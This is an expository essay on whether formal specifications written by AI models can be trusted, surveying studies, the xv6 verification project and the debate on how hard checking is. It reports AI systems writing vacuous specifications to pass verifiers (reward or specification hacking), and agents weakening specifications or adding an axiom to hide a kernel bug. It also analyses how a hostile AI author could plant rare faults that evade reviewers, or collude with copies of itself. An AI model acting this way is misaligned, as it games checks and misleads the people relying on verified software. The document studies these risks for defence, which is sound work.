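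The repair rounds helped every model on correct programs. GPT-5.5 went from 110 successes after the first stage to 166. On incorrect programs the other two models also improved, but GPT-5.5 fell from 256 faithful specifications to 251, although many more of its specifications compiled. Its share of faithful specifications peaked after the first round and then fell. The drop is only five in 903, but it contrasts with the large gain on correct programs. An error message from the verifier doesn't show whether the program or the specification is at fault, and a model that can change only the specification may change it to fit a faulty program.

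GPT-5.5 seems to understand these problems better than its specifications suggest. In a comparison on 557 of the programs, Wang and colleagues used HoarePrompt, a method in which a model describes the program's state step by step in English and then judges whether the program meets the requirement. With GPT-5.5, HoarePrompt accepted 87.5 percent of the correct programs and only 6.4 percent of the incorrect ones. It doesn't produce a proof, but it distinguished correct programs from incorrect ones far better than GPT-5.5's formal specifications, which could confirm only a quarter of the correct programs.

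To get concise answers, Wang and colleagues switched off all three models' thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before it answers. The results therefore don't show what the models can do at their best. HoarePrompt's success suggests that written reasoning helps, but a version with more steps did worse than the standard one, so thinking mode might not solve the problem.

### What happens when acceptance is the goal

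A system that revises a specification until the verifier accepts it can end up with one that requires nothing. Misu and colleagues collected 14,936 verified contracts for Java methods, about 95 percent of them from six language models and the rest from two older tools. Of these, 22.7 percent had no postcondition. In 1,888 cases there was no contract, only the original method, which the verifier accepts automatically. Another 5.6 percent came with altered code, usually in the method body, so the verifier checked a different program from the one in the task.

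By Misu and colleagues' test-based measures, only 35.6 percent of the verified contracts both held on most valid runs and rejected most wrong outputs. For two of the methods they compared, which allowed up to ten rounds of revision, about a third of the verified contracts lacked a postcondition, compared with 2.6 percent for a set of prompts that allowed at most three rounds. The prompts also differ in other ways, so the extra rounds may not be the cause, but one would expect this result from a process that stops as soon as a contract verifies.

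Reinforcement learning puts the same pressure on the model during training. The model produces several answers to each task, a program gives each answer a numerical reward, and the training procedure makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. A verifier can supply rewards automatically and consistently. But if acceptance earns the reward, training favours whatever gets accepted most easily, and a trivial specification is the easiest to satisfy.

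*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), a master's thesis at MIT, shows this with a model trained to write Dafny programs that met specifications it was given. Training raised the average reward on held-out tasks from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581, where 1 means that every program verifies. But the model's answers soon became short and repetitive, so Tan read some of them.

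The postcondition for one task, "Cowbell Packing", required only that the result not be negative, and the model's whole program returned 0. Another task asked for the farm area left after certain deductions. Its postcondition required the result to equal `RemainingFarmArea(a, b)`, which the file defined as ab − a − b + 1, and the model's program only called that function. Tan calls this specification hacking. Training that rewards acceptance is enough to produce it, without any cunning on the model's part.

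The cowbell program gives users wrong answers. The farm program is correct, but the model learned only to copy a name out of the postcondition. Tan also found that the model drifted toward standard pieces of code that compiled but didn't verify, because the reward gave partial credit for compiling.

The inspection covered only five tasks, so it doesn't show how common these patterns were, but results on a filtered set of tasks give some indication. Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the tasks in a larger collection for faithfulness, leaked answers and difficulty, and kept 1,149 of 2,334. On these tasks, the held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. Some of the difference from 0.581 must come from the filter removing easy tasks, whose specifications may have been good.

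A similar mismatch reportedly occurred in mathematics. Tan credits Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, with solving two open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In late 2025, reports spread that it had also proved Erdős problem 124 in Lean. The problem asks, roughly, whether every large enough whole number is a sum of distinct powers of certain given numbers. By these accounts, the proof was valid, but the formal statement allowed the zeroth power, which is always 1. This made the problem much easier than a version from the 1990s that excludes it. Mathematicians also weren't sure which version Erdős had meant. These accounts were informal, so some details may be wrong.

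### Rewards for ruling out wrong outputs

Tan's model couldn't choose its specifications. A model that writes them could make its own task trivial. *SpecRL* is an attempt to prevent this. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, train models to add contracts to existing Dafny programs, with a reward that has four parts:

- 0.05 if the answer contains a Dafny program;
- 0.15 if it compiles;
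- 0.30 if it verifies;
- 0.50 × the fraction of altered outputs that the specification rejects.

The altered outputs are made by running the program on inputs proposed by a language model and then changing the results. Huang and colleagues give four examples for a function that returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty: the list [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] with the wrong results 14, 100 and 3, and the empty list with the wrong result 99.

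A contract could require a nonempty list and a result at least as large as every element. This contract verifies, but it rejects only the output 3. It accepts 14 and 100 because they are large enough, and 99 because its precondition excludes the empty list. It earns 0.50 for the first three parts and 0.125 for the fourth, or 0.625 in all. If the contract also covers the empty list and requires the result to be in the list whenever the list isn't empty, it rejects three of the four outputs and earns 0.875. To earn the full reward, it would also need to require −1 for the empty list.

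Without further rules, an empty contract would still earn 0.50 because it verifies, while a serious attempt that compiles but fails to verify would earn only 0.20. Huang and colleagues therefore give no reward to contracts with clauses such as "ensures true" or "requires false". They also give no reward if the model changes the program or adds an "assume" statement, which makes the verifier accept a claim without proof. A filter that recognised only particular phrases would miss "ensures x = x", which is just as empty and would still earn 0.50.

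Both halves of the reward are necessary. Huang and colleagues tested this on a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. When they removed the reward for rejecting altered outputs, the share of altered outputs that the contracts rejected fell from 22 to 19 percent. When they removed the reward for verification instead, the share rose to 29 percent, but fewer contracts verified than before any reinforcement learning. Without the verification reward, a model can cheat in the opposite way, by writing a contract that rejects every wrong output because it allows no output at all, so no program can meet it.

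A reward based on a reference specification has the weakness described earlier, that the reference may be faulty. In one task, a function searches a list for an item with a given name and reports whether it found one. The reference required only that the item be in the list if the function reports success, so a function that always reports failure would satisfy it. A model trained to write a specification at least as strong as the reference added a requirement to report success if the item comes first in the list. This earned the full reward, so training did not favor anything stronger. The *SpecRL* model required the function to report success exactly when the item is in the list. Its specification rejected all eight altered outputs, while the other model's rejected five and the reference rejected two.

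The results are still modest in absolute terms. Huang and colleagues tested their largest model, which has 7 billion parameters, on 232 programs they hadn't used for training. Its contracts rejected 24 percent of the altered outputs, and 10 percent of its answers passed verification. For GPT-5.1, a far larger model without this training, the figures were 20 and 11 percent.

*SpecRL* also takes the program as its standard of correctness. An output counts as wrong if the program doesn't produce it, so when the program has a bug, the contract that describes the bug exactly earns the highest reward. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their measures show how tightly a contract fits the program and can't recover an intent that the code doesn't express. Their method therefore addresses loose contracts, but training a model this way and then using it to check programs that may be wrong could increase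 the copying that Wang and colleagues found.

The same kind of feedback can help without any training. Misu and colleagues gave three coding agents, the commercial Codex and Claude Code and one the researchers built, scores for their contracts as they worked. With the scores, all three wrote adequate contracts for more tasks, as judged on tests they hadn't seen. From the scores, an agent can see whether the precondition or the postcondition is at fault and whether to loosen or tighten it. A verifier's acceptance doesn't provide that information. This feedback, too, requires a program that somebody already trusts.

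### Models that these studies did not cover

The newest models in COINS date from the last quarter of 2025. Wang and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5.5, without thinking mode, and Huang and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5.1. The Java contracts came from models no newer than Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of the four evaluations covers GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so the percentages may already be out of date.

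Some of these faults will probably decline sooner than others. Models can easily repair errors that stop a specification from compiling when they see the error message. In Wang and colleagues' study, repair raised the share of GPT-5.5's specifications for incorrect programs that compiled from 81 to 94 percent. Looseness also seems to decline as models improve. GPT-5.4-mini let 35 incorrect programs through with weak specifications, and GPT-5.5 let 6 through. Copying fell less, from 48 cases to 27, so it made up 58 percent of the smaller model's false passes and 82 percent of the larger one's. The study compares only two models and the counts are small, but the results suggest that checks for loose specifications will catch a shrinking share of false passes.

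## Why a hostile author is a harder case than an unreliable one

Ordinary error and the pressures of training are enough to explain all the faults in those studies. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), reports that on one benchmark only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. The errors there probably have the same causes. A developer can measure such an error rate on sample tasks and expect a similar rate on other tasks of the same kind. These measurements are much less useful with a hostile author, which could write faithful specifications for the sample and put its one fault in the specification of a system worth attacking.

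Nobody has publicly demonstrated an AI model deliberately sabotaging a formal specification. The possibility still matters, because a reviewer who sees only the finished specification often can't tell a deliberate fault from an accidental one. Training that rewards a model for passing a fixed set of checks can have some of the same effects without malice, because it favours faults that the checks miss.

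### One gap is enough

The basic argument has four steps:

1. A specification covers a huge number of behaviours, and a single wrong one may be all an attacker needs.
2. The author therefore has to get only one gap past the reviewer, while the reviewer has to exclude them all.
3. Nobody can examine every behaviour separately, so reviewers rely on checks that find the usual faults.
4. An author who knows the checks can choose a gap that they miss.

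An obvious postcondition for a function that returns the absolute value of a 64-bit signed integer x is that the result equals x if x is at least 0, and −x otherwise. But these integers run from −2^63 to 2^63 − 1, so −2^63 has no positive counterpart, and negating it in the usual machine arithmetic gives −2^63 again. If the specification also uses machine arithmetic, it is right for every input except −2^63, whose "absolute value" it requires to be negative.

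Review works fairly well against unreliable authors because their mistakes cluster in familiar places, such as empty lists, extreme values and forgotten clauses. Many testers try the largest and smallest values first for this reason. A hostile author also knows about these places and can put errors elsewhere.

But a reviewer who catches an author in one deliberate fault can stop trusting everything that author has written, so an author who plants many faults has to get all of them past review. This deters the author only if people can recognise the fault as deliberate. Anyone who found the fault at −2^63 would put it down to carelessness, which is nearly always the cause of such faults.

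### What random tests can find

Suppose a specification is wrong on a share p of all inputs, and a reviewer compares it with trusted answers on n inputs drawn at random. The probability that at least one test reveals the fault is:

> 1 − (1 − p)^n

If the fault affects 1 percent of inputs, 1,000 tests catch it with probability 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99 percent. If it affects a single 64-bit input, as in the absolute-value example, a million tests catch it with probability of about 5 in 10^14.

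| Inputs affected | Caught by 1,000 tests | Caught by 1,000,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.996% | Practically always |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | Practically always |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| One 64-bit value | 5 in 10^17 | 5 in 10^14 |

More computing power doesn't help much. At a billion tests per second, trying half of all 64-bit values would take about 290 years, and functions that take lists or text have far more possible inputs.

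The figures in the table also assume that the author couldn't predict the tests. If the author has seen a fixed set of 1,000 tests, the specification could be right on those and wrong everywhere else, and rerunning them would never reveal the errors. Reviewers can prevent this by drawing new tests after the author has submitted the specification, but those tests are still unlikely to catch a fault that affects only a single input.

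With an unreliable author, faults that random tests are likely to miss are also unlikely to affect later use, provided that later inputs follow the same distribution as the tests. If a fault affects a fraction p of inputs, the probability that it survives n tests and then affects the next use is p(1 − p)^n. This is largest when p = 1/(n + 1), where it is about 1/(2.7n). After 1,000 tests, the probability is at most about 1 in 2,700, however careless the author was.

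That reassurance holds only if the bad input turns up by chance. If the hostile author, or someone it works for, can send that input, a fault that survived the tests can cause damage at the next use, however small p is.

Even for accidental errors, the limit is too high for some purposes. Lowering it to one in a billion would take about 370 million tests, each with a trusted answer. Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods can't feasibly establish how reliable life-critical software is.

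### Exact but wrong

The checks that need nothing from a trusted source don't find the fault at −2^63 either. The absolute-value specification is feasible and has no precondition that could exclude an input. It also passes the uniqueness check because it allows exactly one output for each input, even though the output for −2^63 is wrong. A hostile author can run all these checks in advance and submit only a specification that passes.

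A reviewer could find this fault by trying to prove that the result is never negative. Most people would think of that theorem, since it is half of what "absolute value" means. In a specification with dozens of clauses, a hostile author could hope to plant a fault that doesn't conflict with any theorem a reviewer is likely to try.

An exact but wrong specification can do more damage than a loose one. A loose specification permits a faulty program, but somebody still has to write that program for harm to follow. IronFleet's specification would have allowed a server to carry out a request twice, but this did no harm because the programmers had written the check that the specification omitted. When a specification is exact but wrong, every program that meets it has the specified fault, and a correct program fails verification. Honest programmers may then put the fault into the product themselves,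 unless the failed proof makes one of them suspicious.

### A standard with a possible back door

Cryptography provides a precedent. Cryptographic software needs random numbers, for instance to make keys. It usually gets them from a generator, which stretches a short secret seed into a long sequence. Nobody who sees part of the sequence should be able to predict the rest.

In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard that included a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Points on such a curve can be added together, and multiplying a point by a whole number n means adding n copies of it. Multiplication is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to work out n from the original point and the result.

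The generator keeps a secret number s, its state, and each round has two steps:

1. Compute sP. Its first coordinate becomes the new state, t.
2. Compute tQ. Output its first coordinate, without the first 16 bits.

In the next round, the generator computes tP and uses its first coordinate as the state. Someone who knows a number d for which P = dQ can take one output, try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, and so recover the point tQ. Multiplying that point by d gives tP, because d × tQ = t × dQ = tP. They then have the generator's next state and can predict everything it will produce. They need a little more output to tell which guess was right.

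Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, who worked at Microsoft, pointed this out in 2007. The standard gave P and Q as long numbers without explaining how Q was chosen. Whoever chose the points could have picked them so that only they knew d. In 2013, journalists reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency had deliberately weakened the standard. NIST withdrew the generator the following year. Nobody has shown publicly that the agency knows d.

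A company could have implemented the generator exactly as the standard described, with a valid proof that it had done so, and the product would still have been vulnerable to whoever chose the constants. The uniqueness check would have passed too, since the standard allows only one output for each state.

This weakness also differs from the fault at −2^63 because it affects every output. Testing more inputs wouldn't have exposed it, since the generator did what the standard required on every one.

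Even a perfect reading of the standard couldn't have settled whether the standard was safe, because a suitable d always exists for its curves and the danger depends on whether anyone knows d. The practical defence is to control how people choose such constants. For example, they can derive Q from a public text by a fixed public procedure, which leaves no practical way to choose Q with a known d.

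### Asking several authors

An obvious remedy is to ask several authors and compare their work. If three authors each make a mistake on one input in 1,000, and their mistakes are independent, at least two of them will be wrong on about three inputs in a million.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption on programs. Twenty-seven students at two universities, working separately, each wrote a program from the same description of a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests wouldn't filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program that had already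 been through several million tests.

Six of the students' programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 percent of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of them eight programs failed at once. In a preliminary analysis, about half the faults involved two or more programs.

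Several programmers had misunderstood the same piece of mathematics. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot about 180. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes the shared failures partly to ambiguity in the description. Knight and Leveson had rejected that explanation because they had rewritten the text after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

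Their result led to years of argument. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had concluded only that the failures of these programs weren't independent. A NASA-led group later reached the same conclusion with 20 other programs. Voting still helped, since a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, and a group of three failed on about 40. But given the programs' individual failure rates, a group of three would have failed on only about one in a million if the failures had been independent.

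Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from five vendors. The agents wrote 69 programs in three languages, and 48 passed the acceptance test. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), on the blog Shape of Code, compares the results with the original ones:

| Programs | Expected joint failures, if independent | Actual joint failures |
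|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs failed less often overall, but in Pascal and Rust their joint failures exceeded the expected number by a much larger factor than the students' did. The nearly equal totals in the last column suggest that agents made the same few mistakes in all three languages.

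These experiments compared programs, and the results may differ for specifications. But the shared mistakes came from misunderstanding the problem, which would lead to faulty specifications just as easily.

Several copies of one model provide even weaker evidence than several people. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier experiment in which the same person wrote all the specifications, in three different languages, so that "independence was syntactic only". Asking one model for a specification in Lean, Dafny and Rocq has the same weakness. The three versions may contain different random slips, but the copies learned from the same data and will tend to share any misunderstandings they picked up from it.

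Using different models helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on one collection of questions, two related models from Meta gave the same wrong answer to 97 percent of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models tended to agree more often when they were wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. Some of this agreement is due to the multiple-choice format, which offers few wrong answers, whereas writers of specifications have far more ways to differ.

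All these results concern accidents. Hostile authors could also agree on purpose, and copies of one model might not need to communicate to do so. Each copy could work out which fault it would choose for the task and expect the others to choose the same one. If they all chose the same fault, a proof that their specifications are equivalent would succeed despite it.

Reviewers can make better use of several authors by investigating every disagreement instead of taking a vote. Knight and Leveson describe two systems that worked this way. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed too much. In a Swedish railway system, signals turned red if two programs disagreed.

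Formal specifications can be compared by trying to prove them equivalent, which covers every input. The proof would therefore fail if a single honest author had handled −2^63 correctly, even if four others had made the same mistake. In the test on Colombian law, at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, so looking into disagreements would have been much more informative than voting. But honest authors also disagree, for instance about the order of ties in a sorted list, and a person who knows the intent has to settle each case.

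### Christiano and Wentworth on checking

Whether people can safely delegate work like this depends partly on how hard it is to check. The AI alignment researchers Paul Christiano and John Wentworth have long disagreed about how hard checking is.

Christiano thinks that checking is much easier than producing in almost every field. It takes less skill to recognise a good paper than to write one, and less effort to expose a fraud than to commit it. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a sudoku, which may take a long time to solve but only moments to check.

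Christiano accepts that a hostile author has the advantage of concentrating on one spot while the reviewer has to watch them all. But he thinks this mainly makes faults hard to find, that people can use other AI systems to find them, and that confirming a fault is usually easy once somebody has pointed it out. Jan Leike likewise argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that a person may struggle to find the bugs in a large program but can much more easily judge a possible bug that a second model points out.

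Wentworth thinks most people overestimate how well they can check things. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he says that if he looked closely at almost any object in his house, he would find flaws he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. He expects people who delegate research to AI to miss flaws in the same way, because they often don't know what they want or what to look for.

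He applies this to formal verification. In his view, formally specifying what a program should do takes at least as much work as writing the program, and a security expert would still distrust the proof's assumptions. He also imagines an AI system giving him a proof that a certain refrigerator is the best one for him. He couldn't judge the proof, because he doesn't understand his own values well enough to know whether its assumptions about them are right.

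In the comments on *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), Wentworth accepts that delegation often works when the product is fairly standard and other experts can tell if someone has done a bad job. One commenter objects that people also judge unusual projects by their results. President Kennedy, for example, couldn't have designed a moon rocket, but anyone could see whether the astronauts had landed and come back. This is a good reply for many projects, but not for a specification with a hidden fault, because a program built to that specification may work perfectly until an attacker sends an input that exploits the fault.

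Wentworth also uses an example from the theory of computation to show that producing something can be trivial even when checking it is impossible. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it stops. Christiano answers that the customer doesn't have to accept every possible program. If it isn't clear that a program stops, the customer can send it back and ask for a clearer one.

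Rocq similarly rejects functions that it can't confirm will finish, and Necula and Lee's operating system rejects code that lacks a valid proof. Christiano's approach therefore works well for proofs. It is harder to apply to specifications, because no author can attach a formal proof that a specification matches what people want. A reviewer can still refuse a specification that is needlessly long or has unexplained constants. NIST could have refused Dual_EC_DRBG because of its unexplained constants.

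A fault in a specification can also be hard to find but easy to confirm. One input and one bad output are enough to support a claim that a specification is too weak. A tool can usually confirm that the specification accepts the pair, and the user has to judge only that case. Almost anyone shown that a specification accepts a negative "absolute value" for −2^63 will agree that something is wrong, although a million random tests would almost certainly have missed that input. No single example can support the claim that a specification has no faults.

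Some faults are hard to confirm even after someone has pointed them out. Fonseca and colleagues showed IronFleet's developers what their specification allowed, and the developers still didn't consider it a bug. Shumow and Ferguson's calculation was easy to check, but the generator stayed in the standard for years, partly because the calculation couldn't show that anyone knew d. Wentworth's point about people who don't understand their own values applies to both cases.

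The two also disagree about what to infer from the lack of well-known examples of flaws that were hard to confirm. Wentworth considers it very weak evidence, because people would usually fail to notice such flaws. Christiano replies that people can try to create them and see how long they take to recognise. He looked at entries from a contest for C programs that hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks quickly once someone had explained them. Researchers could test specifications in a similar way by planting faults, then recording how many the reviewers find and how many they accept as faults when shown.

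For most specifications of ordinary functions, Christiano is probably right that people can confirm a fault once they see it, so the outcome depends on who searches for faults. A reviewer can safely accept a counterexample from an untrusted critic, just as a proof checker can accept a proof from an untrusted author. But a hostile critic can also find a fault and not report it. If the critic is a copy of the author, its failure to report faults is almost no evidence that the specification is correct. Reviewers who can't find an honest critic of similar ability have to rely more on their own reading, so it is important to reduce how much they have to read.

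## How much of a specification can be delegated

Reviewers don't have to read everything an untrusted author writes, because most of the specifications in a large verified system are internal. They are contracts, invariants and lemmas used only to prove the top-level specification, which is the statement users rely on. A bad internal specification can waste effort or make the proof fail, but it can't get a false theorem accepted as long as the proof checker is sound, the top-level specification stays fixed and nobody adds axioms.

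### Two modules and the contract between them

Suppose a program finds the smallest number in a list by sorting the list and returning the first element. It has two modules, Sort and First. The top-level specification, T, applies to every list that isn't empty, and it requires the result to be in the list and no larger than any element. Let S be the contract for Sort. The proof then runs:

> Sort meets S.
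> For every module M that meets S, First using M meets T.
> Therefore First using Sort meets T.

The conclusion doesn't mention S. Someone who wants the smallest number has to read T, but it makes no difference to them who wrote S or why. Here is what happens with different choices of S:

| Contract S for Sort | Proof about Sort | Proof about First |
|---|---|---|
| In order, and a permutation of the input | Succeeds | Succeeds |
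| In order | Succeeds | Fails, because Sort might return an empty list |
| Strictly increasing, and a permutation of the input | Fails on [3, 1, 3] | Succeeds |
| Any postcondition, with a precondition that never holds | Succeeds | Fails, because First can't meet the precondition |
| In order, with the same values as the input, ignoring repeats | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The last contract is too weak to specify sorting, because a module that drops repeated numbers would meet it. But dropping repeats never changes the smallest number, so the fault can't harm anyone who relies only on T.

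Loop invariants, statements that must hold before and after every pass through a loop, work the same way. In Hoare's division routine, a suitable invariant is x = r + y × q. If the author supplies a false invariant, the proof that the loop maintains it will fail. The loop does maintain an empty invariant, such as "true", but the postcondition doesn't follow from it.

This safety lasts only as long as S stays internal. Suppose a second team sees that Sort is verified and uses it to list salaries. If Sort drops repeats, some salaries will be missing from the list. Because that team relies on S directly, S is a top-level specification for them, and somebody has to read it. If they instead write their own top-level specification and try to prove it, they will find the problem when the proof fails.

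### A kernel verified by AI agents

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) uses this division to verify xv6, a teaching operating system whose kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The work took 102 days and produced about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. AI agents wrote the proofs and, with a lot of human direction, the internal specifications. The main theorem limits what can appear on the console. For example, if a user types "echo hello world", the system may print only "hello world" or one of a list of errors. Kaashoek and Zeldovich checked the internal specifications less carefully because any conflict between them would make the proof of this theorem fail.

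One such conflict exposed a bug in the kernel, which sends text to the console through a device with a small queue. One part of the kernel wrote the output of user programs to this queue, and another wrote the kernel's own messages. Each part checked for free space before writing, and each had a valid proof. But each proof assumed that its part had exclusive control of the queue, so the proofs couldn't be combined. Neither part had exclusive control, so if both checked at the same moment, they could together overfill the queue.

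Delegation was safe here, but it took a lot of supervision. The agents were good at proofs but bad at choosing abstractions. They first specified every file operation in terms of the raw contents of disk blocks, and the specifications grew so long and fragile that the agents couldn't finish the proofs. They succeeded only after Kaashoek and Zeldovich made them introduce abstract files and directories. Some agents worked for days without getting closer to a proof, and three parts of the project needed three attempts each.

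Agents also weakened specifications to make their own proofs easier, which happened often while each function's specification and proof shared a file. Under the conditions above, a weakened specification can't make the final theorem false, but it hides a problem until another proof needs the missing guarantee. Kaashoek and Zeldovich moved specifications and proofs into separate files, which made it clearer to the agents what not to change.

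Two other incidents show why those conditions matter. In one, an agent couldn't prove a function correct because of a bug it hadn't noticed, so it changed the kernel's code and added an axiom that hid the bug. Axioms are part of the trusted base, so the project automatically lists every axiom the main theorem depends on.

The other incident involved a theorem stating that files survive a crash. The agents' version assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every reboot, which made the theorem vacuous. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich hadn't read all of it. They learned of the problem only when they asked an agent whether every part of the project was finished. Because crash safety was one of the project's goals, a human needed to read the theorem's statement, which isn't necessary for an internal lemma.

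### Proving the layers together

A top-level specification can rely on very long definitions. For example, a theorem about a C program depends on a definition of C, which may fill a book even if the program's requirement fits on a page.

Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT, argues in the essay *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* that engineers can reduce this burden by verifying more of the system. Suppose a program tries to read the 101st element of a sequence of 100. Its programmers might have verified it assuming that such a read returns a safe default value. The compiler's developers might have verified their work under the usual rule for C, which lets the compiler do anything in this case, including removing safety checks from the program. Both proofs are valid, but the compiled program may be dangerous.

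In an end-to-end proof, a single theorem covers the program, the compiler and perhaps the processor. The definition of C then has the same role as S in the sorting example. If it guarantees programmers too much, the proof about the compiler fails, and if it guarantees too little, the proof about the program fails. Once both proofs succeed, the definition doesn't appear in the final theorem, so only the specifications at the top and bottom of the stack have to be trusted. Chlipala adds that the middle layers may still have faults that the top-level specification doesn't cover.

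Engineers have built small systems this way. In *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*, Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021) verified the software and processor of a network-controlled lightbulb. In *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server*, Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues (2024) verified all the software in a server that changes one bit of state when it receives an authenticated message. Chlipala's essay describes the server as a garage-door opener. Its developers used several programming languages and verification tools, but the final theorem depends on the definition of only one language, the processor's machine language.

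The xv6 theorem is likewise about the bytes of the compiled kernel, so nobody has to trust the C compiler or a definition of C. Rocq can list every definition that a theorem's statement uses, which allowed Kaashoek and Zeldovich to measure how much a reader would have to check:

| Part of the xv6 project | Lines | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts of kernel functions | 85,030 | Internal |
| Other kernel abstractions and invariants | 145,938 | Internal |
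| What the console may show | 1,591 | Top-level |
| Initial contents of the disk, apart from the generated data | 37 | Top-level |
| Models of the machine, its memory and its devices | 2,999 | Top-level |
| Standard model of the RISC-V processor | 21,212 | Top-level |

A reader can skip about 231,000 lines of internal specifications. The rest, excluding the processor model, is still 4,627 lines, which isn't much shorter than the kernel itself. The main benefit is that these lines are easier to judge than the kernel, because the reader has to decide whether a given console output is acceptable instead of considering every way eight processor cores might interfere with one another.

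Most of the remaining lines also describe a machine rather than what anyone wants, so people can test them against real machines. Kaashoek and Zeldovich compared their model with an emulator, a RISC-V board and a simulated processor. Other people also use the standard processor model and may notice faults in it, but it still contained a bug that let one core restore a memory mapping another core had just removed. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found the bug when they couldn't complete a proof about memory mappings. Hardware tests can't check the 1,591 lines about the console, because those lines describe what users should see.

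Engineers can also simplify the top-level specification by proving that a more detailed one meets it. *From C to Interaction Trees* (2018) describes a small network server, written in C, that handles several clients at once. One proof shows that the program follows a detailed model, and a second shows that the model meets a simpler specification in which the server handles one client at a time. The detailed model is then internal to the proof, and users can read the simpler specification instead.

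### Specifications that their users test

An end-to-end theorem covers one system, but many projects share the same compilers, libraries and kernels. The developers of a shared component can't know every theorem in which its specification will be internal. Appel, Beringer and colleagues (2017), in *The Science of Deep Specification*, call for what they term deep specifications. SoS-VO's *The Science of Deep Specification*, a summary of the same project, defines the four properties these must have:

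- rich: they describe the component's behaviour in detail;
- formal: they use a mathematical notation with a clear meaning;
- live: machine-checked proofs connect them to the actual code;
- two-sided: they are connected both to implementations and to the programs that use them.

The fourth property provides a test of the specification. The project's slides, DeepSpec (2016), give the definition of C as an example. CompCert's developers proved their compiler correct against it, and other researchers used it to build Verifiable C, a system for proving C programs correct. A definition with weak guarantees makes a compiler easier to verify, but the author of a C program needs strong ones. Each group's proofs therefore tend to expose faults that the other group's proofs would miss.

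This kind of test would probably have found two of the faults described earlier. An attempt to prove that one request raises IronFleet's example counter by exactly one would have failed. A proof attempt that combined Wi-Fi's handshake with its encryption would also have failed, because the packet counts repeat.

But users' proofs check only the guarantees they rely on. If every program that uses leftpad also counts code points, all the proofs will succeed even though the columns are misaligned. A hostile author who knows how existing users rely on a component could put a fault in behaviour that none of them needs. A later user who tried to prove something that depends on that behaviour would discover the fault, but one who trusted the component's reputation might not.

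### An old program as the specification

When engineers replace a program, they can use the old one as the specification of the new one:

> for every input x, new(x) = old(x).

An existing program can serve as the specification for its replacement. Such a specification allows exactly one output for each input, and nobody has to write the intent down. It suits a rewrite in a faster or safer language, where users are content with what the program does. Engineers can also write a simple, slow program to serve as the specification for a complicated, fast one. For example, insertion sort takes only a few lines, so it is far easier to check than a sorting program that divides the work among many processors.

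A program can serve as a specification for its inverse. *Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026) presents a language in which people write only specifications and a language model writes the programs and proofs. Its specification for turning text into a whole number uses the function that prints whole numbers. The result must be the number that prints as the given text, or 0 if no number does.

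The language also requires a proof that only one result satisfies the specification, which catches some faults in the printing function. If that function left out minus signs, 5 and −5 would both print as "5" and the proof would fail. But a function that printed digits backwards would pass, because different numbers would still print differently. The specification would then require the new program to read "21" as 12.

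A specification taken from an old program includes the program's bugs. In xv6, a program can end a process by calling kill with the process's number. Unused entries in the kernel's table of processes have the number 0, so kill(0) marked the first unused entry as killed. The next process to get that entry died as soon as it started. An agent asked to specify what the code did could have described this behaviour exactly and proved that the code had it. The bug broke none of the kernel's internal safety invariants, so proving those invariants wouldn't have revealed it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich noticed it because the specification of kill looked strange, and they changed the code so that kill(0) does nothing.

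Copying can also make a specification too strong. If the old program happened to list employees with equal salaries alphabetically, the new one must do the same, even if nobody cares about that order. Engineers can allow exceptions, but each exception adds top-level text that somebody has to read.

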